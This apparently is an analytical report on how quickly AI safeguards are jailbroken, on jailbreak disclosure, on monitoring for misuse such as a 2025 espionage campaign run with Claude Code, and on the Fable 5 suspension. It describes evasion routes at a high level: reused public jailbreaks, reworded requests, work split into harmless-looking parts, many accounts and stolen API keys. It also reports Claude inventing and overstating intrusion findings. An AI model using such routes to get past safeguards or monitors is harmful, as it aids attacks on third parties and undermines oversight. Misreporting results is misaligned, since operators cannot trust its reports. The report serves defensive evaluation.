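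The institute found that more capable models were, on average, only slightly more resistant to attack. It used data from a public competition that it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked AI agents. It compared each model's score on GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, with how often a selection of the competition's attacks succeeded against it. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in GPQA score accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. But GPQA is an imperfect measure of capability, and the competition covered many kinds of harmful request, so the result doesn't show how capability and resistance are related in biology alone. The institute adds that a more capable model may even be easier to attack if the system monitoring it is weaker than the model.

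### Newer tests from 2026

The institute (UK AISI) had not published a second edition of its trends report by late November 2026. The newer results come mainly from developers' own publications.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds in which the institute attacked the model's cybersecurity safeguards and OpenAI repaired them. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before launch on 9 July, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

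About seven months after the institute published the seven-hour result, a well-funded developer's flagship model was still jailbroken within hours in a domain the developer was trying hard to protect. Cybersecurity is harder to guard than biology because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things, so this jailbreak doesn't mean that progress had reversed. On OpenAI's deliberately difficult test sets, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology examples but only 80.6% of cybersecurity ones.

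As in the ChatGPT agent tests, the institute's testers had help that an outsider would lack, including live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. An outside expert would probably need longer, but nobody has published a measurement of the difference.

Expert hours are becoming a less useful measure because developers now search for jailbreaks automatically. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on this for GPT-5.6. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark under the best universal jailbreak from that search, barely below its normal 83.6%. With blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

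The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI assessed in September 2026, look better. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous family. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour while preserving the model's ability to do the task. But OpenAI, which had access to the model's reasoning and the company's internal policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. The company added mitigations and continued testing. Astra's safeguards are probably stronger, but a launch announcement that mentioned only the four firms' results would have made them look stronger than they were.

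### Days after launch

Public claims of jailbreaks appear much sooner after release than the times experts took might suggest. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and two days later Alex Albert, a student who ran a website collecting jailbreaks, announced one that he said worked every time. In 2025 the security company NeuralTrust announced jailbreaks of xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 within two days of their launches. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, 11 days after its release. It failed all 50 of their tests, according to Fortune (2025).

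The table gives a well-documented early jailbreak claim for each model. People often post jailbreaks on social media within hours of a launch, so someone may have jailbroken a model earlier than the table shows.

| Model and launch | Who made the claim | Days after launch | What they showed | Independent confirmation | Developer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Alex Albert | 2 | Advice on hacking a computer | Anyone could try the published prompt | OpenAI had said at launch that jailbreaks remained possible |
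| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | Cisco and University of Pennsylvania | 11 | Harmful answers to all 50 test prompts | Other testers also found weak safeguards | None known |
| Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | NeuralTrust | 2 | Instructions for an incendiary weapon, a drug and a toxin, in about 30% to 67% of attempts | None known | None known |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | NeuralTrust | 1 | Instructions for an incendiary weapon | None known | None known |
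| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, late April 2026 | FAR.AI | About 16 | Harmful answers to 98–100% of requests in every domain tested | None known | None known |
| Grok 4.5, 2026 | FAR.AI, on 29 July 2026 | Not established | A reliable break for under $300 | None known | None known |

The Grok 4.5 result comes from FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compared four models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

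The table includes these six models because somebody attacked them and publicized the attack, so it can't show what share of releases avoid being jailbroken. Some of those who claimed jailbreaks also had a commercial reason to be quick. NeuralTrust, for example, sells security for AI systems, and a jailbreak attracts the most attention in the week when the new model is in the news.

The short intervals also make the attackers' work look faster than it was. Dataconomy (2025) reported that NeuralTrust jailbroke GPT-5 by combining two techniques, one of which it had disclosed in June, two months before the model came out. The company reused something that had worked on other models rather than studying GPT-5's safeguards from scratch and defeating them in a day.

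### The jailbreak that outlived its model

FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the clearest example of reuse. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) first asked the model directly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it refused every request. They then tried three attacks that required no machine learning expertise.

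One attack took about 45 minutes of an attacker's time and another about 150 minutes, and each succeeded on 99.6% of requests. The quickest took about 15 minutes and succeeded every time. Someone had made it for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media, and it worked unchanged on the new model.

At least one reviewer had expected this. *DeepSeek V4*, an online review written three days after the model's release, found no independent safety tests of the model. The reviewer predicted that the weaknesses of earlier versions would probably carry over, since DeepSeek had not announced any change to its safeguards.

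The 16 days in the table therefore measure how long FAR.AI took to test the model and publish, not how long the safeguards lasted. A working universal jailbreak was public before the launch, so anyone who had kept a copy could have used it on the first day.

Struppek and colleagues also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. They ran their attacks through DeepSeek's online service. The company could still add a classifier there, but it has no control over copies that people have already downloaded.

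A developer can avoid this failure with little effort by collecting every public jailbreak of its earlier models and running them all against the new one before release. OpenAI did this for Astra and found no significant loss of protection. Failing such a test is good evidence that safeguards won't hold, but passing it is weak evidence that they will, because it covers only old attacks. A developer also learns little from testing with plain harmful requests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused all of them but was jailbroken with 15 minutes of work.

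### What "jailbroken in 48 hours" can mean

NeuralTrust's claim about GPT-5 and the expert tests of the same model can both be correct, because they concern different safeguards. NeuralTrust obtained instructions for a simple incendiary weapon, which are easy to find elsewhere and which OpenAI's strictest safeguards were not built to block. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI reported that GPT-5's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse were stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3. NeuralTrust's claim shows that the model's general refusals were easy to get around, but it provides almost no information about whether a novice could get help with a virus.

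The claim that a model was "jailbroken in 48 hours" could mean that a chatbot swore at someone, or that a method got accurate answers to every question a weapons project would raise. Some reported jailbreaks may not have needed a trick, since the institute found that models sometimes answer harmful requests directly, even in a category that the developer has tried to protect.

To interpret a jailbreak claim, readers need to know how many questions the attacker asked and in which domain, how often the attack worked, and whether the answers were as good as an unguarded model's. They also need to know whether the attacker faced the whole product or only the model without its classifiers. The GPT-4 and GPT-5 claims give little of this information. The DeepSeek R1 test was broader, with 50 requests, but these ranged from misinformation to chemical recipes, and a count of failures doesn't show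 how useful the answers were. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro test comes closest to the institute's definition of a universal jailbreak, because its results include success rates by domain and a check that the model remained capable.

Even a narrow jailbreak claim can have large consequences. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), an alleged narrow cybersecurity jailbreak led the US government to shut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. The developer's response to a claim matters because it is often the only way for outsiders to learn whether the claim was serious and whether the vulnerability is still open. For most of the claims in the table, no response is known.

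### Why silence is hard to read

A lack of announced jailbreaks does not prove that the safeguards are holding, because the people who broke them may not be allowed to say so. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, point out that OpenAI and Anthropic make participants in their bounty programmes sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Some researchers refuse to sign, and anyone outside the programmes who finds a jailbreak that gets help with biological or chemical weapons has no safe official way to report it. Posting it publicly would help attackers, so a responsible person may keep quiet.

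Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) offer less, excluding jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Anyone checking the public record would have found no sign of that jailbreak until he wrote about it ten months later.

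Confidential jailbreak bounties distort comparisons between developers. A company that pays for jailbreaks and forbids participants to discuss them will have fewer public claims against it than a company with no bounty, even if their models are equally vulnerable. For example, testers found four universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's last-generation classifiers, and outsiders know this because Anthropic's researchers published the number.

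Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest here, since FAR.AI tests models for developers and would benefit from wider access. But their account also fits malicious users' incentives. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. Such a group has no reason to announce a method that works, and some attackers may be better off saving theirs for a more capable model.

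In July 2026 a jailbreaker claimed to have a technique that worked on all the leading models but withheld the details, so outsiders can't verify the claim and developers can't act on it. It is still too plausible for developers to dismiss, because the institute has broken every system it has tested. FAR.AI failed to break Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that month, but this doesn't refute the claim, because FAR.AI was using its own attacks. The claim also doesn't prove that any particular safeguard is weak.

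Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them, pass them to every affected developer and publish how often they occur and how long fixes take. The clearinghouse could confirm that a withheld technique works without making it public. In July, researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to an existing centre for coordinating software vulnerabilities. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

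Until something like this exists, a month without an announced jailbreak should change a developer's mind only slightly. For example, a developer might start out 90% sure that somebody will find a universal jailbreak within a month of launch, and think that anyone who finds one has a 60% chance of announcing it. After a month without an announcement, the developer should still be about 78% sure that somebody has found one. If only 20% of finders would announce it, the figure is 88%. These percentages are invented to illustrate that silence is weak evidence when many finders have reasons to keep quiet.

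### The base rate for a release decision

A developer releasing a widely used model should expect that someone will almost certainly claim publicly to have jailbroken it within the first few days. Because such claims are so common, a claim alone is weak evidence that the safeguards have failed, and a release plan that treats every claim as an emergency will become unworkable within the first week. The plan needs people ready to find out quickly what the claimant actually obtained from the model.

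In domains without dedicated classifiers, it is safest to assume that a broad jailbreak will work on launch day. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for requests in these domains, and old public methods often work on new models. If serious harm is possible in one of these domains, the developer can't count on refusal training to prevent it.

Even where a developer has invested heavily in safeguards, as in biology, it should assume that a universal jailbreak exists and ask how soon somebody will find it. The institute has found one in every system whose safeguards it has tested. Even if those tests covered only 15 of the more than 30 systems it has studied, 15 successes out of 15 would imply, with 95% confidence, that at most about 18% of similar systems would have resisted.

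A rough calculation can convert expert hours into calendar time. In the earlier example of a model with a million users, people spend 1,000 hours a week attacking it. If one hour in a hundred comes from someone as skilled as the institute's testers, the model faces ten hours of expert attack a week. At seven expert hours per jailbreak, the first would appear in the first week. Outsiders lack the institute's privileged access, so they might need ten times as long, and the first jailbreak would then take about seven weeks. Neither figure is a forecast, but a developer with no better evidence should plan for a jailbreak within weeks rather than years.

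The remaining protection then depends on how long repairs take. If attackers find a new universal jailbreak every seven weeks and each one works for ten days, the safeguards can be bypassed about a fifth of the time, which matches the worse end of Anthropic's estimate for Opus 4. If attackers find one every week and repairs still take ten days, the safeguards can be bypassed almost all the time. Private jailbreaks increase the exposure in both cases, because the developer can't begin a repair until it notices the jailbreak.

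Some future model may do much better than this, and the Astra results suggest that progress is possible, but the developer should have to show it. Under the constant-rate assumption used for the bug bounties, showing with 95% confidence that experts need more than 70 hours on average would require the developer to have testers as good as the institute's work for about 210 hours with no successful jailbreaks.

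## Misuse found by monitoring: the 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude

Developers can't count on blocking every attacker, so they also have to detect the ones who get past their safeguards. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that was using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. The group had got around the model's refusals, and it may have been attacking its targets for two weeks before monitoring detected it.

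### From first attack to last ban

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

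The group used Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run software by itself. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, but the group made its requests look legitimate. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking into it. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, sometimes at several operations per second.

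That December, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Congress that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm (House Committee on Homeland Security hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). An automated system flagged the activity, and people then investigated. Asked why detection had taken so long, Graham said that the group had hidden where its traffic came from, broken the work into parts that looked harmless, and deceived the model. It had also used many accounts.

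Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also shared technical details with other AI companies. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building an early-warning system for autonomous attacks.

Claude worked fast enough that two weeks was a long time. In one of Anthropic's examples, it took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness. In another, it took two to six hours to copy a database and sort the contents by intelligence value. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to victims' systems on to other teams. Banning a Claude account doesn't cut off access to a victim's network, so the warning probably mattered more to those victims than the ban.

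### Doubts about the account

Outside experts disagreed about how autonomous the operation had been (Live Science, *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*). Some thought Anthropic had exaggerated Claude's independence and played down the human role, and some suspected the claims were marketing (TechRadar, *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*). Dan Tentler, a cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs that would verify the campaign (PC Gamer, *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*).

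The sceptics are right to question the 80% to 90% figure, because Anthropic never said what it was a percentage of. In the two examples Anthropic timed, the operators spent minutes and Claude spent hours, so humans accounted for around 4% of the time. But a few minutes spent choosing a target may matter more than hours of scanning. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

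Anthropic is not known to have replied to these critics directly, but Graham's testimony a month later added some detail. He estimated that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. He based the attribution on the group's network infrastructure, its choice of targets and its working hours, which followed the Chinese working day and national holidays. The public report contained no technical indicators that outsiders could compare with their own records.

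For a release decision, the two weeks matter more than Claude's exact share of the work. The two-week figure also comes only from Anthropic, which counted from the first attack it could confirm, so the campaign may have started earlier.

### More cases in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they don't show typical misuse. But some of them suggest how much attackers can do before they are banned, and how little a ban may hinder them.

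One hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude. The attacker's traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners. An affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

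The largest case was an attempt to copy Claude's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. In May, Anthropic also banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but the operator returned within days.

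### Why detected cases are a lower bound

These reports are good evidence that misuse happens and that Anthropic catches some of it, but they can't show what share it catches. Ten detected campaigns would mean about 11 in total if monitoring catches 95% of all campaigns, and 50 if it catches 20%. A rise in detected cases could come from more misuse or better monitoring.

The detected cases are also probably the easier ones to detect. Anthropic says it eventually detected the espionage campaign because the activity was sustained. A group working at the pace of an ordinary programmer would have given the automated systems less to detect. Each developer sees only the part of an operation that runs on its own models.

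The number of cases found by monitoring is a lower bound on misuse only if investigators have confirmed that those cases were misuse. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not claim that the scientists in its biology case studies meant any harm.

Findings of no misuse call for the same caution. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models and pointed to their stronger safeguards as an explanation. It also reported that employees of the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable's cyber abilities and switched to models they considered less well guarded. The Zhipu report fits that explanation, but both findings come from Anthropic's own monitoring. Anthropic would also have found no malicious activity if its monitoring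 had missed it.

Outside reports are one way to estimate how much misuse a developer's monitoring misses. Suppose victims, police and other AI companies independently uncover ten campaigns that used a model, and the developer had already flagged four of them. The developer could then estimate that its monitoring catches about 40% of campaigns. The true share could be lower, because campaigns that outsiders notice may also be unusually easy for the developer to notice.

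### Planting misuse before release

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before real campaigns can test its safeguards, but it can hire testers to imitate those campaigns. The testers would use harmless stand-in tasks, sent through ordinary accounts and mixed in with real traffic, without the reviewers knowing. Such a test could measure four things.

| Measure | What the developer records | What real cases show |
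|---|---|---|
| Recall | The share of planted campaigns that monitoring finds | Unknown, because nobody can count the misses |
| Time to detection | Days from the first harmful request to the first human investigation | Up to two weeks from the first confirmed attack by GTG-1002 |
| Harm before detection | How much of their plan the testers complete | A handful of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets |
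| Return after a ban | Days until banned testers have working access again | "Within days" for the operator of the virology platform |

The test has to count campaigns as well as messages, because a monitor may flag most openly harmful messages and still miss an operation whose individual messages look innocent. It also needs a fair number of campaigns. If monitoring finds all of 20 planted campaigns, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that recall is at least 86%. To show recall of at least 95% with the same confidence, monitoring would have to find all of 59 planted campaigns.

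The planted campaigns should last as long as real ones, unlike OpenAI's two-day enforcement test for ChatGPT agent. Some testers should also use credentials borrowed from a consenting customer, since attackers with stolen keys get past checks that look for suspicious new accounts. Even a careful test covers only the kinds of misuse its designers thought of.

### Ten thousand false flags

A monitor's false-positive rate matters as well as its recall, because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with 95% recall flags 95 of the harmful ones and misses five. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one in a hundred of the flags that reviewers receive is correct.

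Reading every flag at five minutes each would take about 840 hours a day, or 105 people working eight-hour shifts. Perfect recall would add only five true flags, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would spare reviewers about 9,000 false ones. If a developer publishes its recall without its false-positive rate, readers can't tell whether reviewers can keep up.

A second automated check can reduce the number of false flags. If it keeps 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, reviewers get about 90 true flags and 100 false ones. The improvement will be smaller if both checks make the same mistakes, such as flagging a security engineer who is testing their own company's network.

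Reviewing accounts instead of single conversations can help even more. Suppose every user has 20 conversations a day, and five accounts have all 100 harmful ones. If reviewers look only at accounts with at least three flags in a day, they will almost certainly see all five. If false flags fell at random, reviewers would see an innocent account only about once every two days.

In practice, the security engineer would be flagged repeatedly, while an attacker who spread the 100 conversations over 100 accounts would never reach three flags on any one account. GTG-1002's use of many accounts shows why investigators have to work out which accounts belong together.

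### Slow campaigns, fast harm and returning users

Monitoring works best against attackers who need an AI model for a long time. As a rough approximation, suppose that detection is equally likely at any moment and takes *D* days on average. The chance that an attacker who needs *T* days finishes undetected is then e^(−*T*/*D*).

| Time the attacker needs | Chance of finishing if detection takes 14 days on average | Chance of finishing if detection takes 1 day on average |
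|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.7% | 96% |
| 34 hours | 90% | 24% |
| 14 days | 37% | Less than 0.001% |
| 90 days | 0.2% | Practically zero |

The 34 hours correspond to the theft of login tokens by the ShinyHunters affiliate. One user needed about an hour to have Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic's classifiers allowed that request because the work focused on weakening a virus, but the case shows how much help a user can get in one sitting. When a single answer or an afternoon of use is enough to cause harm, even very fast monitoring comes too late, and the developer has to rely on blocking the request.

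The model assumes that detection ends the project, so the last row of the table may overstate the protection against biological weapons projects, which would probably take a novice months. Suppose instead that the attacker keeps their work after each ban and needs three days to get a new account. With detection every 14 days on average, they would be banned about six times during 90 days of use, and the project would take about 109 days instead of 90. If they needed 30 days to get each new account, the project would take more than nine months.

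So a developer that finds misuse quickly but lets banned users straight back in delays them very little. The UK institute's example safety case includes the time it takes to get a new account, and Anthropic's experience with the virology platform suggests that an organised operator may need only a few days to get one.

Some systems built with Claude also keep working after the user is banned. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local computers with a different AI model, so closing the consultant's account stopped further development but did not shut the system down.

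### Privacy and data that developers don't keep

Finding patterns across weeks and accounts requires stored conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason for the 30-day retention rule for Fable 5. A 30-day window would have covered the whole known espionage campaign up to its detection, but it would cover only a third of a three-month project at any one time.

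Storing conversations reduces the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. In the base-rate example, reviewers would open about 10,000 harmless conversations a day, some of which might contain medical records or legal advice. Many companies, especially in regulated industries, had relied on zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing them. Anthropic at first made this unavailable for models as capable as Fable 5, which many regulated customers found difficult to accept.

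Anthropic then designed a replacement that lets customers keep the stored conversations in cloud accounts they control. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any flags to the customer's own staff. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026, and in the meantime offered eligible customers zero retention for their own internal applications.

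OpenAI is working on the same problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's earlier checks for customers with zero retention judged each interaction separately. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, is meant to find patterns across related interactions. OpenAI says customers have to provide storage that they control. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal.

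Both designs protect confidential data much better than ordinary retention does. Anthropic's version works well if an attacker has stolen a bank's credentials, because the bank wants to be warned. It works badly if the customer is the attacker or doesn't investigate the warning, so vetting customers is part of the safeguard.

A developer that offers a model both with and without data retention should therefore plant test campaigns in both kinds of traffic and report the results separately. High recall on stored conversations does little good if attackers can move to a service that stores nothing. The virology platform had used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and after the bans in May its users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero retention.

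## The release, suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule with Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier. The company and the government disagreed about how much to infer from one small gap in the safeguards, and Anthropic's pre-launch tests could not resolve the disagreement.

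### The evidence at launch

In April Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. It offered that model only to vetted organisations that defend important software, through its Project Glasswing programme. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic described Fable 5 as having similar abilities. Glasswing partners got Fable 5's underlying model without the cyber safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

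Much therefore depended on the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that without them the model wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of trials on a set of Firefox flaws. Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model Anthropic had previously released to the public, succeeded in 8.8%.

Fable 5's cyber safeguards use the probe-and-classifier design that Cunningham and colleagues had tested. When the classifiers block a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does, a conclusion that holds as long as the classifiers work.

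Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement, reports that over 1,000 hours of bounty testing produced no universal jailbreak. The system card describes the cyber tests in more detail.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
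| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions within hours, and later some multi-step attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, and about five more on an automated method | An exploit for a Firefox flaw, but no universal jailbreak |
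| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

Testers spent the 1,000 hours attacking Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe, since each probe has to be trained on a particular model's internals. If participants in the private bounty worked at the same pace as those in the public one, their 2,000 submissions took about 20 hours. By the 3/*N* rule, finding no universal jailbreak in 20 hours is compatible with a rate as high as one every seven hours. Bounty participants also had no API access to automate their attacks and couldn't rewind a conversation after a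 block. Anthropic itself listed all these limits.

The UK institute's result deserves more weight, because its experts attacked the safeguards Anthropic was about to launch. Within a few hours, they got the model to answer questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Two days later, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not yet to finish long tasks reliably. The institute called these results interim and warned against treating the time taken as a measure of robustness, because its testers had to adapt their methods to a new setting. Anthropic disclosed at launch that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

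The unnamed partner's perfect score isn't directly comparable with the institute's much less favorable result, because the partner used public jailbreaks and the institute developed its own. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand only several days of continuous attack by leading experts.

Nearly all this evidence concerns cybersecurity. The launch announcement reports no comparable attack tests for the new biology and chemistry classifiers. Anthropic said it blocked most requests in both fields because it was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough. Broad blocking leaves attackers fewer openings, but it doesn't show how easily they could disguise a biology question as something else.

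### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these requests the safety margin. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

As an invented example, suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for likely harm, and a disguise cuts any score to a tenth. A clearly harmful request that would score 90 scores 9 when disguised, so it gets through if the developer blocks everything above 50, but not if the developer blocks everything above 5. A request that would score 30 scores 3 when disguised and gets through even the stricter classifier, but it was much less likely to be dangerous. The stricter classifier also blocks a student's legitimate question that scores 10.

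The safety margin affected some users more than others. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of all sessions, but for security engineers and biologists they affected the work they most wanted the model for. When a request was blocked, these users got Opus 4.8 instead. The model without safeguards was about ten times as good as Opus 4.8 at writing Firefox exploits. Anthropic accepted this drawback so that it could release Fable 5 earlier.

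Because of the margin, a successful jailbreak does not always produce something harmful. Anthropic distinguishes attacks that only reach into the margin from those that unlock something harmful, and calls the first kind minor. This is sensible, because an attacker gains nothing from a harmless answer that the classifier would normally block. But it leaves the developer to decide which bypasses matter. Anthropic published its detailed list of what the cyber classifiers should block only after Fable 5 had returned, so an outsider with a successful bypass in June could not have checked it against that list.

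### A public claim and a report from Amazon

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. He posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what he said were the model's internal instructions.

According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that he had only talked the model out of its conversational refusals and had not defeated the separate classifiers. The company also said that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information from public sources. Opus 4.8 may have written the first group of answers after a block.

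Anthropic's reply is plausible, because refusal training is the weakest layer in most models and Anthropic did not rely on it to stop the worst misuse. But Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product, and outsiders can check little of the claim or the reply from screenshots without the full conversations.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, made the more consequential finding. They gave Fable 5 software with known vulnerabilities. The model declined to review the code for security problems but repaired it when they reworded the request. Because a model has to find a flaw to repair it, an attacker could use the same approach to find flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

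Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear why Amazon tested the model or what the other companies said.

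### The order of 12 June

Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 down, and offered no details of the threat. Another source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned launch and that the government had not objected.

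Anthropic received the written directive at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

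Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply with the order but considered it a misunderstanding. It said the government had supplied only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if such a finding justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks.

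Anthropic complained that the order followed no transparent legal process and lacked an adequate technical basis. It did not object to government intervention in principle. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

### What the government could reasonably fear

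Officials had some grounds for alarm. Anthropic had said that a model with these abilities was too dangerous for the public without strong safeguards, and a simple change of wording had got past one of those safeguards. On 12 June, an official could reasonably wonder whether other simple changes would get past more important safeguards. The UK institute's partial success added to this concern. The institute had also judged that the model, without safeguards, could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them.

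A source familiar with the administration's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. An official said the administration did not consider other companies' models a comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos. Fortune (2026) cited reports that fears of unauthorised Chinese access had also contributed to the order.

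Those fears might help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had already removed that model's cyber safeguards for its vetted users, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave those users no new capabilities. The order took a strong defensive tool away from organisations that protect important software.

### What Anthropic and outside reviewers found

Anthropic tested whether the Amazon technique had given anyone new abilities. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the particular answers in Amazon's report gave no one new abilities.

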